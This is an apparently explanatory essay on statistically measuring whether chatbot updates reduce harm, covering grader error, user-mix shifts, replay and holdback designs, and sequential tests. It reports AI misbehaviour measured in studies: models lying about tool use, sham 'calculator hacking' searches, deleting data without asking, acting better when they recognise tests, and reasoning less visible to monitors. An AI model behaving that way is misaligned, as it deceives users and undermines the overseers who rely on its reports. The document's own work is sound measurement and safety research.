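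Users may even prefer harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Their share of rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the people who give feedback may have changed.

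Incident databases collect published accounts of AI failures. They can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to put in a grader's instructions, and consequences that never appear in a chat log. They omit private harms, mild ones, and any that nobody connected with an AI system. Like OpenAI's count of police referrals, they don't include a measure of exposure, and a rise in entries may only reflect more interest from journalists. Reports and databases are useful for deciding what to measure, but estimating a harm rate requires a sample with known selection probabilities.

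### How many messages to grade

To compare two rare rates, the analyst needs roughly this many graded messages from each period:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the earlier and later harm rates, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. The sum p₁ + p₂ accounts for sampling error, because the variance of a rare count is about equal to its average. For a fall from 10 to 7 per 100,000, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.00017 ÷ 0.00003², or about 1.17 million messages per period.

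| Harm rate at the start | To detect a 50% fall | To detect a 30% fall | To detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per 10,000 | 37,000 | 117,000 | 1.17 million |
| 10 per 100,000 | 371,000 | 1.17 million | 11.7 million |
| 10 per million | 3.7 million | 11.7 million | 117 million |

These numbers apply to showing that the rate of harm fell at all, not that it fell by some minimum amount. For still rarer harms, a sample may contain no cases, and it can then give only an upper bound on the rate.

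Labelling a larger sample reduces only sampling error. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily swings in Pinterest's measurements come less from sampling than from borderline labelling decisions and changes in what people post.

The formula also assumes that messages are independent, which is often false when several come from one user. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the average user sent 50 messages a week, each affected user would send about 10 such messages. If the same messages were spread randomly across all users, about 1.5 percent of users would send at least one, ten times as many. OpenAI's figures describe what users write, but harmful answers probably cluster similarly.

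Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages sampled per user and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same user. For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that another message from an affected user is harmful too. In the example, 9 of the other 49 messages from an affected user are also harmful, so ρ is about 0.18. If reviewers take 10 messages from each user, the design effect is about 2.7, and 1.17 million graded messages give about as much information as 440,000 independent ones.

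Messages from the same user tend to be alike, so treating them as independent can make a confidence interval too narrow. An analyst who draws single messages from billions largely avoids this problem, because the sample will rarely include the same user twice. It matters more when the sample consists of whole accounts or conversations, or when a few heavy users dominate a small risky group. Analysts usually correct for it by repeatedly resampling users instead of messages to calculate the interval, which keeps each person's messages together. They should also check how much of the harm comes from the heaviest users. If one account produces 30 of 100 harmful outputs, the harm rate falls by about 30 percent when its owner cancels.

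### When the grader makes mistakes

People cannot read a million messages every quarter, so the grader is usually a model. At Pinterest, labelling by a language model costs about 95 percent less than labelling by people. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless outputs it correctly passes. If h is the true harm rate, then

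share flagged = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

When harm is rare, the second term can be far larger than the first. The table shows flags per 100,000 messages for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8.

| Situation | True harms | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.999 | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| Harm halves | 5 | 0.999 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
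| Only the grader improves | 10 | 0.9995 | 8 | 50 | 58 |

Halving the true harm rate cuts the number of flags by less than 4 percent, while raising the specificity to 0.9995 cuts it by about 46 percent with no change in safety. A company that tracked flagged outputs would hardly notice the first change and could report the second as a large safety improvement.

Solving the equation for h gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

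h = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At the starting point this is (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ 0.799, or 10 per 100,000, which is the correct rate. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. An analyst who assumed a specificity of 0.9991 would get 22 per 100,000, and one who assumed 0.9989 would get a negative harm rate. Estimating the specificity to within 0.0001 would require labelling about 380,000 harmless outputs by hand, and even that precision is not enough here.

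### Keeping the grader the same

If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same in both periods, most of this difficulty disappears. The false flags are almost equal and cancel when the analyst subtracts one period from the other:

fall in share flagged = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × fall in harm rate

In the example, flags fall by 4 per 100,000, and dividing by 0.799 gives the true fall of 5. This correction works only if the grader stays the same, which is the reason to freeze it, including its exact model version and instructions.

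False flags still add noise. Using flag counts alone, the analyst would need about 23 million graded messages per period, instead of 1.17 million, to detect a fall from 10 to 7 per 100,000. If people check every flagged output and discard the false flags, the analyst needs only about 1.46 million machine-graded messages and 1,600 hand checks per period, assuming a sensitivity of 0.8.

Checking only flagged outputs would leave the missed harms uncounted. In the example, the grader misses 2 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages, and a random audit of 10,000 unflagged outputs has only an 18 percent chance of finding one or more. So the audit should oversample outputs that the grader came close to flagging, with the same reweighting as before. It still needs some outputs drawn at random from everything the grader passed, because the worst misses may be ones the grader scored as perfectly safe.

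When a supplier withdraws the model used as the grader, the analyst has to regrade the old sample with the replacement model. In the table's last row, the old sample would also produce 58 flags per 100,000 under the new grader, so the apparent fall of 46 percent would disappear. Pinterest keeps the grader's model version the same where it can, and periodically relabels older samples when policies or instructions change.

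Even a frozen grader can become less accurate when the model it grades changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions, with a third model judging the answers. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same estimate of the judge's accuracy for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

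The study measured correct answers rather than harm, but the same thing could happen between two versions of a chatbot. If the new version phrases dangerous advice more politely, the old grader may miss more of it. The audit therefore needs hand-labelled outputs from both versions.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model as a warning sign. A low value shows that the grader is unreliable, but when the harm is rare, a grader with a high value can still be wrong about most of what it flags. The grader in the worked example scores 0.8 out of a possible 1, and 93 percent of its flags are false.

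Hand labels contain errors too. People miss a larger share of positive cases when they are rare, according to Epping and Caplin's *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). After a real fall in harm, reviewers might therefore miss more of what remains, proportionally, which would make the improvement look bigger than it is. In an experiment with medical images, Epping and Caplin varied how often positives appeared among the practice items that gave labellers feedback. They recommend adjusting that share and asking labellers for probabilities, which analysts can then recalibrate, instead of yes-or-no answers.

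### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a rate estimated from a large machine-labelled sample. The analyst labels a small random subset by hand, measures the error in the machine's rate on that subset, and subtracts it from the machine's rate in the large sample.

Suppose a machine checks 100,000 answers for a fairly common fault, such as flattering the user, and flags 6.0 percent. In a separate random sample of 2,000 answers, it flags 118 and human reviewers flag 100, so it overcounts by 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6.0 percent gives a corrected estimate of 5.1 percent. If the machine and the reviewers both flag 80 of the same answers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.76 points, compared with 0.96 for the 2,000 human labels alone. Adding the machine labels therefore improves precision as much as about 1,160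 more human labels would.

Inaccurate machine labels make the estimate less precise but never bias it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight on machine labels when they are uninformative.

Neither method helps much with very rare harms if people label a uniform sample of outputs. For the grader in the worked example, with 10 harms per 100,000 messages, the variance of the basic prediction-powered estimate is about ten times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, and the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is about sixteen times. PPI++ avoids this increase, but even with unlimited machine labels it lowers the variance by only 6 percent. When harms are this rare, people should mainly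 label flagged and high-risk outputs, with weights to correct for the selection.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous monitoring. Each round combines a few new human labels with many machine labels. The monitor raises an alarm when the average error rate has clearly risen above the starting rate by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how often the analyst checks the results. Like the hospital test that Dolin and colleagues propose, the monitor can detect deterioration but not improvement.

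### Harms that come to light late

Some harms happen after the conversation ends. A person may lose money to a scam that a chatbot helped write, and the developer may hear of it months later or never.

Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 100 conversations a month lead to a harm that someone eventually reports, half of them within 30 days and the rest over the following year. At the end of June, the count for June will be below 50 and the count for January will be above 50, even though the rate of harm hasn't changed. To compare months fairly, the analyst should count only harms reported within a fixed time, say 30 days after the conversation, and leave out conversations less than 30 days old.

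While waiting for outcomes, analysts use proxies, which are measures they can take now and expect to rise and fall with the harm. Sharma and colleagues usually could not see what users later believed or did, so they measured the potential for distorted beliefs. They found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A fall in that rate would show that the model behaved differently, but would not be enough to show that fewer people came to believe false things.

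A proxy can also stop tracking the harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which of about 590,000 payment transactions were fraudulent. The proxies always detected a change in the kinds of transactions, but they failed when the transactions looked the same and the link between their features and fraud had changed. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be users who ask the same questions and get the same answers, but start acting on advice they used to ignore.

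Methods that calibrate a classifier once and then reuse it have a similar weakness. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) used labels on comments from August 2021 to estimate how many comments were toxic on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in later weeks. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) does something similar for product experiments, using earlier labels and records of what users saw. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it works only if a given score keeps meaning the same thing. A model update might change that, so a claim about an update needs new labels on data from before and after it.

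### Graders that fail silently

Harm can become less visible without becoming rarer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

The measuring system can also break without anyone noticing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a safety classifier gives no error message when its accuracy drops from 95 to 80 percent. Leong also tested three reasoning models as graders. Such models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and that text counts towards the length limit on their replies. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. The software gave the empty replies a default score.

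The failures can also occur mainly in the dangerous cases. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return valid scores for half of the harmless prompts, but about 117 tokens for harmful prompts with an added attack string. Leong did not separate the effect of harmful content from that of longer prompts, but a grader with a limit between those two numbers could appear to work on ordinary traffic while failing on most attacks. If the grader returns empty replies for 30 percent of harmful conversations and these count as "harmless", its sensitivity drops from 0.8 to 0.56. Once people have removed the false flags, the measured harm rate is 30 percent lower than it would have been without the empty replies.

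One safeguard is to watch for sudden changes in the distribution of the grader's scores. Leong's version detected 87 percent of artificial shifts, but it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms when normal traffic was more varied than the traffic used to calibrate it. An alarm also doesn't show whether the grader is failing or what users ask has really changed.

A more direct check is to count missing scores as failures and to mix known harmful conversations into the grader's work every week, leaving them out of the harm rate. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 receives 1,000 of these conversations each week, it should catch about 775 to 825 in most weeks. A drop to 700 would mean that the grader had changed, and someone would need to check any fall in that week's harm rate by hand.

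## Separating a better model from a different set of users

A harm rate can fall while the model gets worse for every group of users. Suppose ordinary users of a chatbot receive 5 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages, while vulnerable users, such as people in a mental health crisis, receive 200. Vulnerable users send 5 percent of the messages, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 14.75. An update then raises both groups' rates by 20 percent, to 6 and 240. Meanwhile the product attracts many office workers, and vulnerable users' share of the traffic falls to 2 percent. The overall rate is now 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 240 = 10.68, and the company can truthfully report a 28 percent fall.

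Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a paper from 1951, though *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) traces similar observations to 1899. In a famous case from 1973, Berkeley admitted 44.5 percent of male and 30.4 percent of female applicants to graduate study. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) attributes the gap to women and men applying to different departments. It also presents a method for dividing a difference between two rates among its causes.

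The fall in the chatbot's harm rate can be divided in the same way. The old model with the new users would have had a rate of 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 8.90. The change in users therefore lowered the rate by 5.85 and the worse model raised it by 1.78, but the company saw only the net fall of 4.07.

Four methods can recover the deterioration. The table shows what each would find in this example if its assumption held.

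| Method | Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain before-and-after comparison | 14.75 | 10.68 | The users and their requests stayed the same |
| Reweighting to the old user mix | 14.75 | 17.70 | People within each recorded group stayed the same |
| Replay of old conversations | 14.75 | 17.70 | Old requests resemble new ones, and the replay reproduces real conditions |
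| Concurrent holdback | 8.90 | 10.68 | Users of one version do not affect users of the other |
| Staggered rollout | 8.90 | 10.68 | Without the update, early and late groups would have changed alike |

### Reweighting to a fixed user mix

The analyst reweights by calculating a harm rate for each group of users in each period, then averaging these rates using the same user mix for both periods. Epidemiologists call this standardization and use it to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. With the old mix, the later rate is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 240 = 17.70, which is 20 percent above the baseline. Risk-adjusted control charts apply a similar correction continuously.

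The choice of user mix matters when groups change by different amounts. Suppose the update had instead cut the rate for ordinary users from 5 to 4 and raised it for vulnerable users from 200 to 220. The overall rate would rise slightly with the old mix, from 14.75 to 14.80, but fall by 6.5 percent with the new mix, from 8.90 to 8.32. The analyst should specify the mix in advance and publish each group's rate as well.

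Reweighting also needs enough data on small groups. Suppose reviewers grade a million randomly chosen messages from each period of the original example. The misleading fall to 10.68 would be statistically significant, at about two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error), but the real rise to 17.70 would not, at only 1.3 times its standard error. The rise is harder to detect because the later sample has just 20,000 messages from vulnerable users, and reweighting gives them two and a half times their natural weight. Oversampling vulnerable users fixes this problem.

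Even a very large sample cannot correct for changes in a trait that the company does not record. Suppose a quarter of the vulnerable users are in acute danger and receive 650 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages, while the rest receive 50, so the group averages 200. If the share in acute danger drops to a tenth, the group's rate falls to 110 with the same model. An analyst who knows only that these users are "vulnerable" would credit the model with a 45 percent improvement.

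A group can also disappear from the data. Once OpenAI places teenagers in a separate version of ChatGPT, the main version has no later rate for them. Weighting can't correct for this because it requires each group to appear in both periods, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise on why no amount of data can replace cases that nobody observed under comparable conditions.

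The analyst should sort users by what was known before the model replied. Suppose the company counts people as vulnerable when they express distress at any point in a conversation. A new version that upsets people would then move some ordinary users into the vulnerable group, and weighting the results to adjust for a different mix of users would hide part of the harm.

### Replaying old conversations

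Replay, the method OpenAI used before releasing GPT-5.4, keeps the requests fixed. The analyst draws a random sample of stored conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and grades the new version's reply. If the old version answers the same messages under the same conditions, any difference beyond chance comes from the versions rather than from unrecorded traits of the users.

A replay can test only the parts of the deployed system that it includes. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated from replayed conversations that about 0.056 percent of the model's replies would potentially break the company's harassment policy. The replay left out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected a lower rate in real use. Such a result can support a claim about the model, but it cannot show whether a new filter made the whole system safer.

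Replay also leaves out how people adapt to a new version. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning et al., 2024) measured this effect with image generators. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to different versions of OpenAI's DALL-E and asked each to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a target picture. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51 percent of that improvement. The other 49 percent came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

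In another group, a language model rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which erased 58 percent of the gain. A replay that omitted the rewriting would have given a badly wrong picture of what those people received.

The experiment measured picture quality, but users' adaptation to a new model could affect harm just as much. People who learn that the model can carry out long tasks may ask it for more dangerous ones. A good replay result therefore supports the claim that the new version handles past requests better, but it does not establish whether people now receive less harm.

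### Running two versions at once

In a concurrent holdback, the company keeps the old version running for a random share of users while everyone else gets the new one. Both groups experience the same news, holidays and advertising campaigns, and each adapts to the version it has. In the opening example, the holdback group would show 8.90 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages and the group with the new version 10.68, which would refute the claim that the update made the system safer.

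The company should keep each user on one version rather than assign a version to each message, because people cannot adapt to a version that keeps changing. It should also check that the groups stay separate. If people who want dangerous answers open new accounts until they get the old version, the old version's harm rate will rise and the new one will look safer than it is.

Early results can mislead even in a randomized comparison. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group, where one group saw a special page after an application update. Page views dropped significantly in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third week. A chatbot's users may likewise spend the first days after a release trying unusual requests.

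Sometimes a holdback is hard to defend. Suppose an update cuts harmful outputs to vulnerable users from 200 to 100 per 100,000 messages, and these users send 50 million messages a week. Keeping 1 percent of them on the old version would expose that 1 percent to about 500 more harmful outputs every week. Once a company has good evidence that the old version causes serious harm, it should not keep people on it just to measure the difference. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, for instance, leaving a random share of users on it would have been hard to justify.

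Long-term holdbacks, which keep some users on the old version, also face practical obstacles. Running two versions costs more than running one, a law may require a safeguard for everyone, and business customers may not accept different behaviour for different employees. *SQR* (2018), which describes LinkedIn's system for releasing changes in stages, warns that companies often leave long-term holdbacks running and end them without learning anything. It recommends them mainly where people are likely to change how they use a feature over time. Safety updates often meet that condition.

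If keeping some users on the old version would endanger people, the company can give that version copies of current requests and grade its answers without showing them to users. This avoids outdated requests, but it doesn't show how a conversation with the old version would have continued, because users wrote their later requests in response to the new version.

A staggered rollout gives the update to different groups on different dates, so the groups still waiting serve as a temporary comparison. Suppose the rate in the first group falls from 12 to 9 per 100,000 after its update, while the rate in a group still waiting falls from 12 to 10.5. The first group's rate would probably have fallen to 10.5 without the update, so the update's effect is the fall from 10.5 to 9, or 14 percent, rather than the 25 percent found by comparing the first group before and after.

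The calculation fails if the groups would have changed differently even without the update. Companies may release it first to employees or paying customers, who differ from other users. Choosing the order at random removes this problem on average. A company may also fix faults between stages, so that the last group receives a different update from the first.

*Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) shows how a company can combine the two methods. The developers of a new user interface gave it to a small group, waited a week, and found no significant decline in their main measures. They then extended it to roughly eight times as many people, and later to a further group. After choosing a version for everyone, they ran a "backtest", keeping some users on the old version to check the decision over a longer period. One week with a small group would be too little to support a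 claim about rare harms.

### How well replay predicted real harm rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's replay results with what happened after release. It analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model graded replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as lying about what its tools had done.

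The sample of ChatGPT traffic leaves out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, customers who build on OpenAI's API, the coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. People may well choose Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions. If more of them did so, the measured harm rate could fall even if the model did not change.

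The researchers preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4:

- Replay would predict harm rates better than assuming that each rate stayed at GPT-5.2's level.
- Replay would also predict them better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a hard test set made of requests that had caused failures before.
- GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct in ChatGPT at or above about 3 cases per 100,000 replies.

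The data did not support the hypothesis that replay beats a forecast of no change. Replay came closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which a few common faults dominated, was no better. Replay did far better on lies about tools and far worse on fabricated facts.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, actual |
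|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, the sham web searches that GPT-5.1 introduced. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low.

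Replay was more useful for large changes. Across the three transitions between models, 13 changes in disallowed content were at least 1.5-fold and had a comparable hard-test score. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, while the hard test prompts did so for 7. Three of the hard test's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 and the hard test on 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage. Two of the three transitions were also retrospective, so the researchers could have known the outcomes when they built the method.

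Replay got only one large change wrong, the one in sexual content. The replayed rate fell by a third from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and failures on the hard test, the other pre-release method, also fell. But the rate in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast were 10 per 100,000, the real rate would typically be about 7 or 15. That is too imprecise to establish a 20 percent improvement. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weak evidence about change over time, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every version. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is just under 0.9 both for replay and for the forecast of no change.

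Because Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts, readers can see how the forecasts changed. They filed the first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay system and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Later they corrected two errors, and both corrections made replay look worse. The probability of replay's advantage over the hard test prompts arising by chance was 13 percent with the first forecasts, 0.6 percent with the second and 4.7 percent after the corrections. They therefore do not count that result as confirmation.

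An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misconduct, as predicted. Misconduct at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, so a sample of this size should have included some. The conclusion assumes that the audit notices any fault that occurs at least ten times. The only support for this assumption from these releases is that the method, applied afterwards to GPT-5.1, would have caught calculator hacking, which was unusually common in that model.

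### Where the forecasts went wrong

A replay forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed or because the replay does not reproduce real conditions. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because these requests came from GPT-5.4's actual use, any difference between the replay rate and the real rate came from the replay environment. Comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's answers to GPT-5.2's conversations isolated the effect of the changed requests.

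The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect they had generated replies through different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and have since changed this.

An analyst should therefore compare replayed rates only with other replayed rates. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000 in real use but 37.6 in replay. Comparing its real-use rate with GPT-5.4's replayed rate of 36.5 would suggest a 35 percent improvement, but the two replayed rates are almost the same, and harassment in real use rose by 13 percent.

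Comparing two replays cancels only errors that affect both versions equally. Errors are less likely to be equal when the models use tools, because a new version may call them in ways the old one never did. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation at first mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

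### When rates move between updates

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. The change between models was greater only for the quarter of categories with the largest variation.

Changes in what users ask can make simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. Suppose these changes typically move a model's weekly harm rate about 20 percent away from its average. If an analyst compares one week before an update with one week after it, an update that does nothing will appear to cut harm by at least 20 percent about one time in five. Grading more messages from those two weeks would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct for the change in what users asked.

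Comparing the eight weeks before an update with the eight weeks after it would reduce the risk to about 1 percent if the weeks varied independently. They often do not, because a school term or a popular new use can last for months. A better check is to pick dates on which the company changed nothing and calculate the before-and-after difference around each. If a quarter of these dates show a fall of 20 percent or more, a fall that large after a real update is poor evidence of progress.

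The finding has two weaknesses. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use, so some of the variation came from the deployed system rather than its users. Some may also be sampling error. If the weekly rates come from the study's main samples, GPT-5 has about 200,000 conversations spread over 14 weeks, and a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear only once or twice a week. In either case, a difference between two periods is not enough to show that the model caused it.

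### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If each new version recognises tests more often, scores can improve while behaviour towards users stays the same. Replay reduces this problem because the requests come from real people. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in replay and in tests of scheming, which check whether a model will secretly work against its instructions.

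| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked separately, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
| The model's reasoning considers how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 long internal coding tasks with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 90 percent interval for Astra's rate is 33 to 66 percent of Sol's. If the flags are accurate, this supports a claim of at least a 20 percent improvement on these tasks.

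However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of its runs, against 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is helpful evidence, but the exclusion misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

The monitor also judged misconduct by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the measured fall in misconduct may therefore have occurred because the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misconduct. For this to explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the misconduct by Astra that it would have caught in Sol.

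Replayed rates from different reports are not comparable. OpenAI earlier reported serious misalignment in 0.01 percent of GPT-5.5's replayed coding tasks, while Astra's figure is 0.063 percent. Between the two reports, OpenAI changed the tasks it replayed and raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, so Astra was not necessarily six times worse.

### What an outsider can replay

People outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations with older OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues gave 100,000 of these conversations to each of three newer models. Forecasts from these replays missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat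 forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A sample of 100,000 conversations can reveal a large difference between versions in how often a rare fault occurs, but not a modest one. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that a fault must occur about 3 times per 100,000 replies to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 replies.

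The conversations are also old and short. About two thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are a single greeting. For six kinds of misconduct linked to tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for other kinds. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either, but this mattered less, since hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

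Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of these models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misconduct, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The judge may favour OpenAI's models, and the second judge they tried was also an OpenAI model.

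An outsider testing a claim of improvement needs answers from both the old and new versions. Since developers withdraw old models, the outsider should run the old version while it is still available and save its answers, so that one grader can later label both sets.

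## Sequential tests for data that keep arriving

The calculations so far mostly assume that an analyst fixes a sample size and tests once. A deployed chatbot produces new data every day, and a team with a live dashboard will be tempted to announce an improvement in the first good week. Sequential tests let the team test as often as it likes while keeping the risk of a false positive below a stated limit.

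### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

A test at the 5 percent significance level has a 5 percent risk of a false positive only if the analyst runs it once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the risk when researchers repeat a two-sided 5 percent test at equally spaced points as the data accumulate.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
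| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Ten independent tests at the 5 percent significance level would produce at least one false positive about 40 percent of the time. Testing one growing sample ten times carries a lower risk because each test reuses the earlier data, but the risk keeps rising with every additional test.

Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter cutoff at each look than a single test would. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that a cutoff of 1.07 percent at each of ten looks keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two standard versions. Pocock's design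 uses the same cutoff at every look, which is 1.58 percent for five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's design starts with an extremely strict cutoff and relaxes it to 4.17 percent by the fifth look, close to the usual 5 percent.

Both designs suit a clinical trial with a planned end. But a chatbot may stay in use for three months or three years, and its developer can't say beforehand how many times the data will be analyzed.

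### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published a different solution in 1945, and manufacturers used it to check the quality of wartime production. It compares two exact hypotheses, such as an old harm rate p₀ and a lower, claimed rate p₁. After N messages with k harmful outputs, the analyst calculates how much more probable the data are under the claimed rate than under the old one. For rare harms, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is approximately

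ln L = (p₀ − p₁) × N − k × ln(p₀ ÷ p₁)

The analyst accepts the claim when L reaches (1 − β) ÷ α and accepts the old rate when L falls to β ÷ (1 − α), where α is the risk of a false positive and β is the risk of missing a true improvement. With α at 5 percent and β at 20 percent, the limits are 16 and 0.21.

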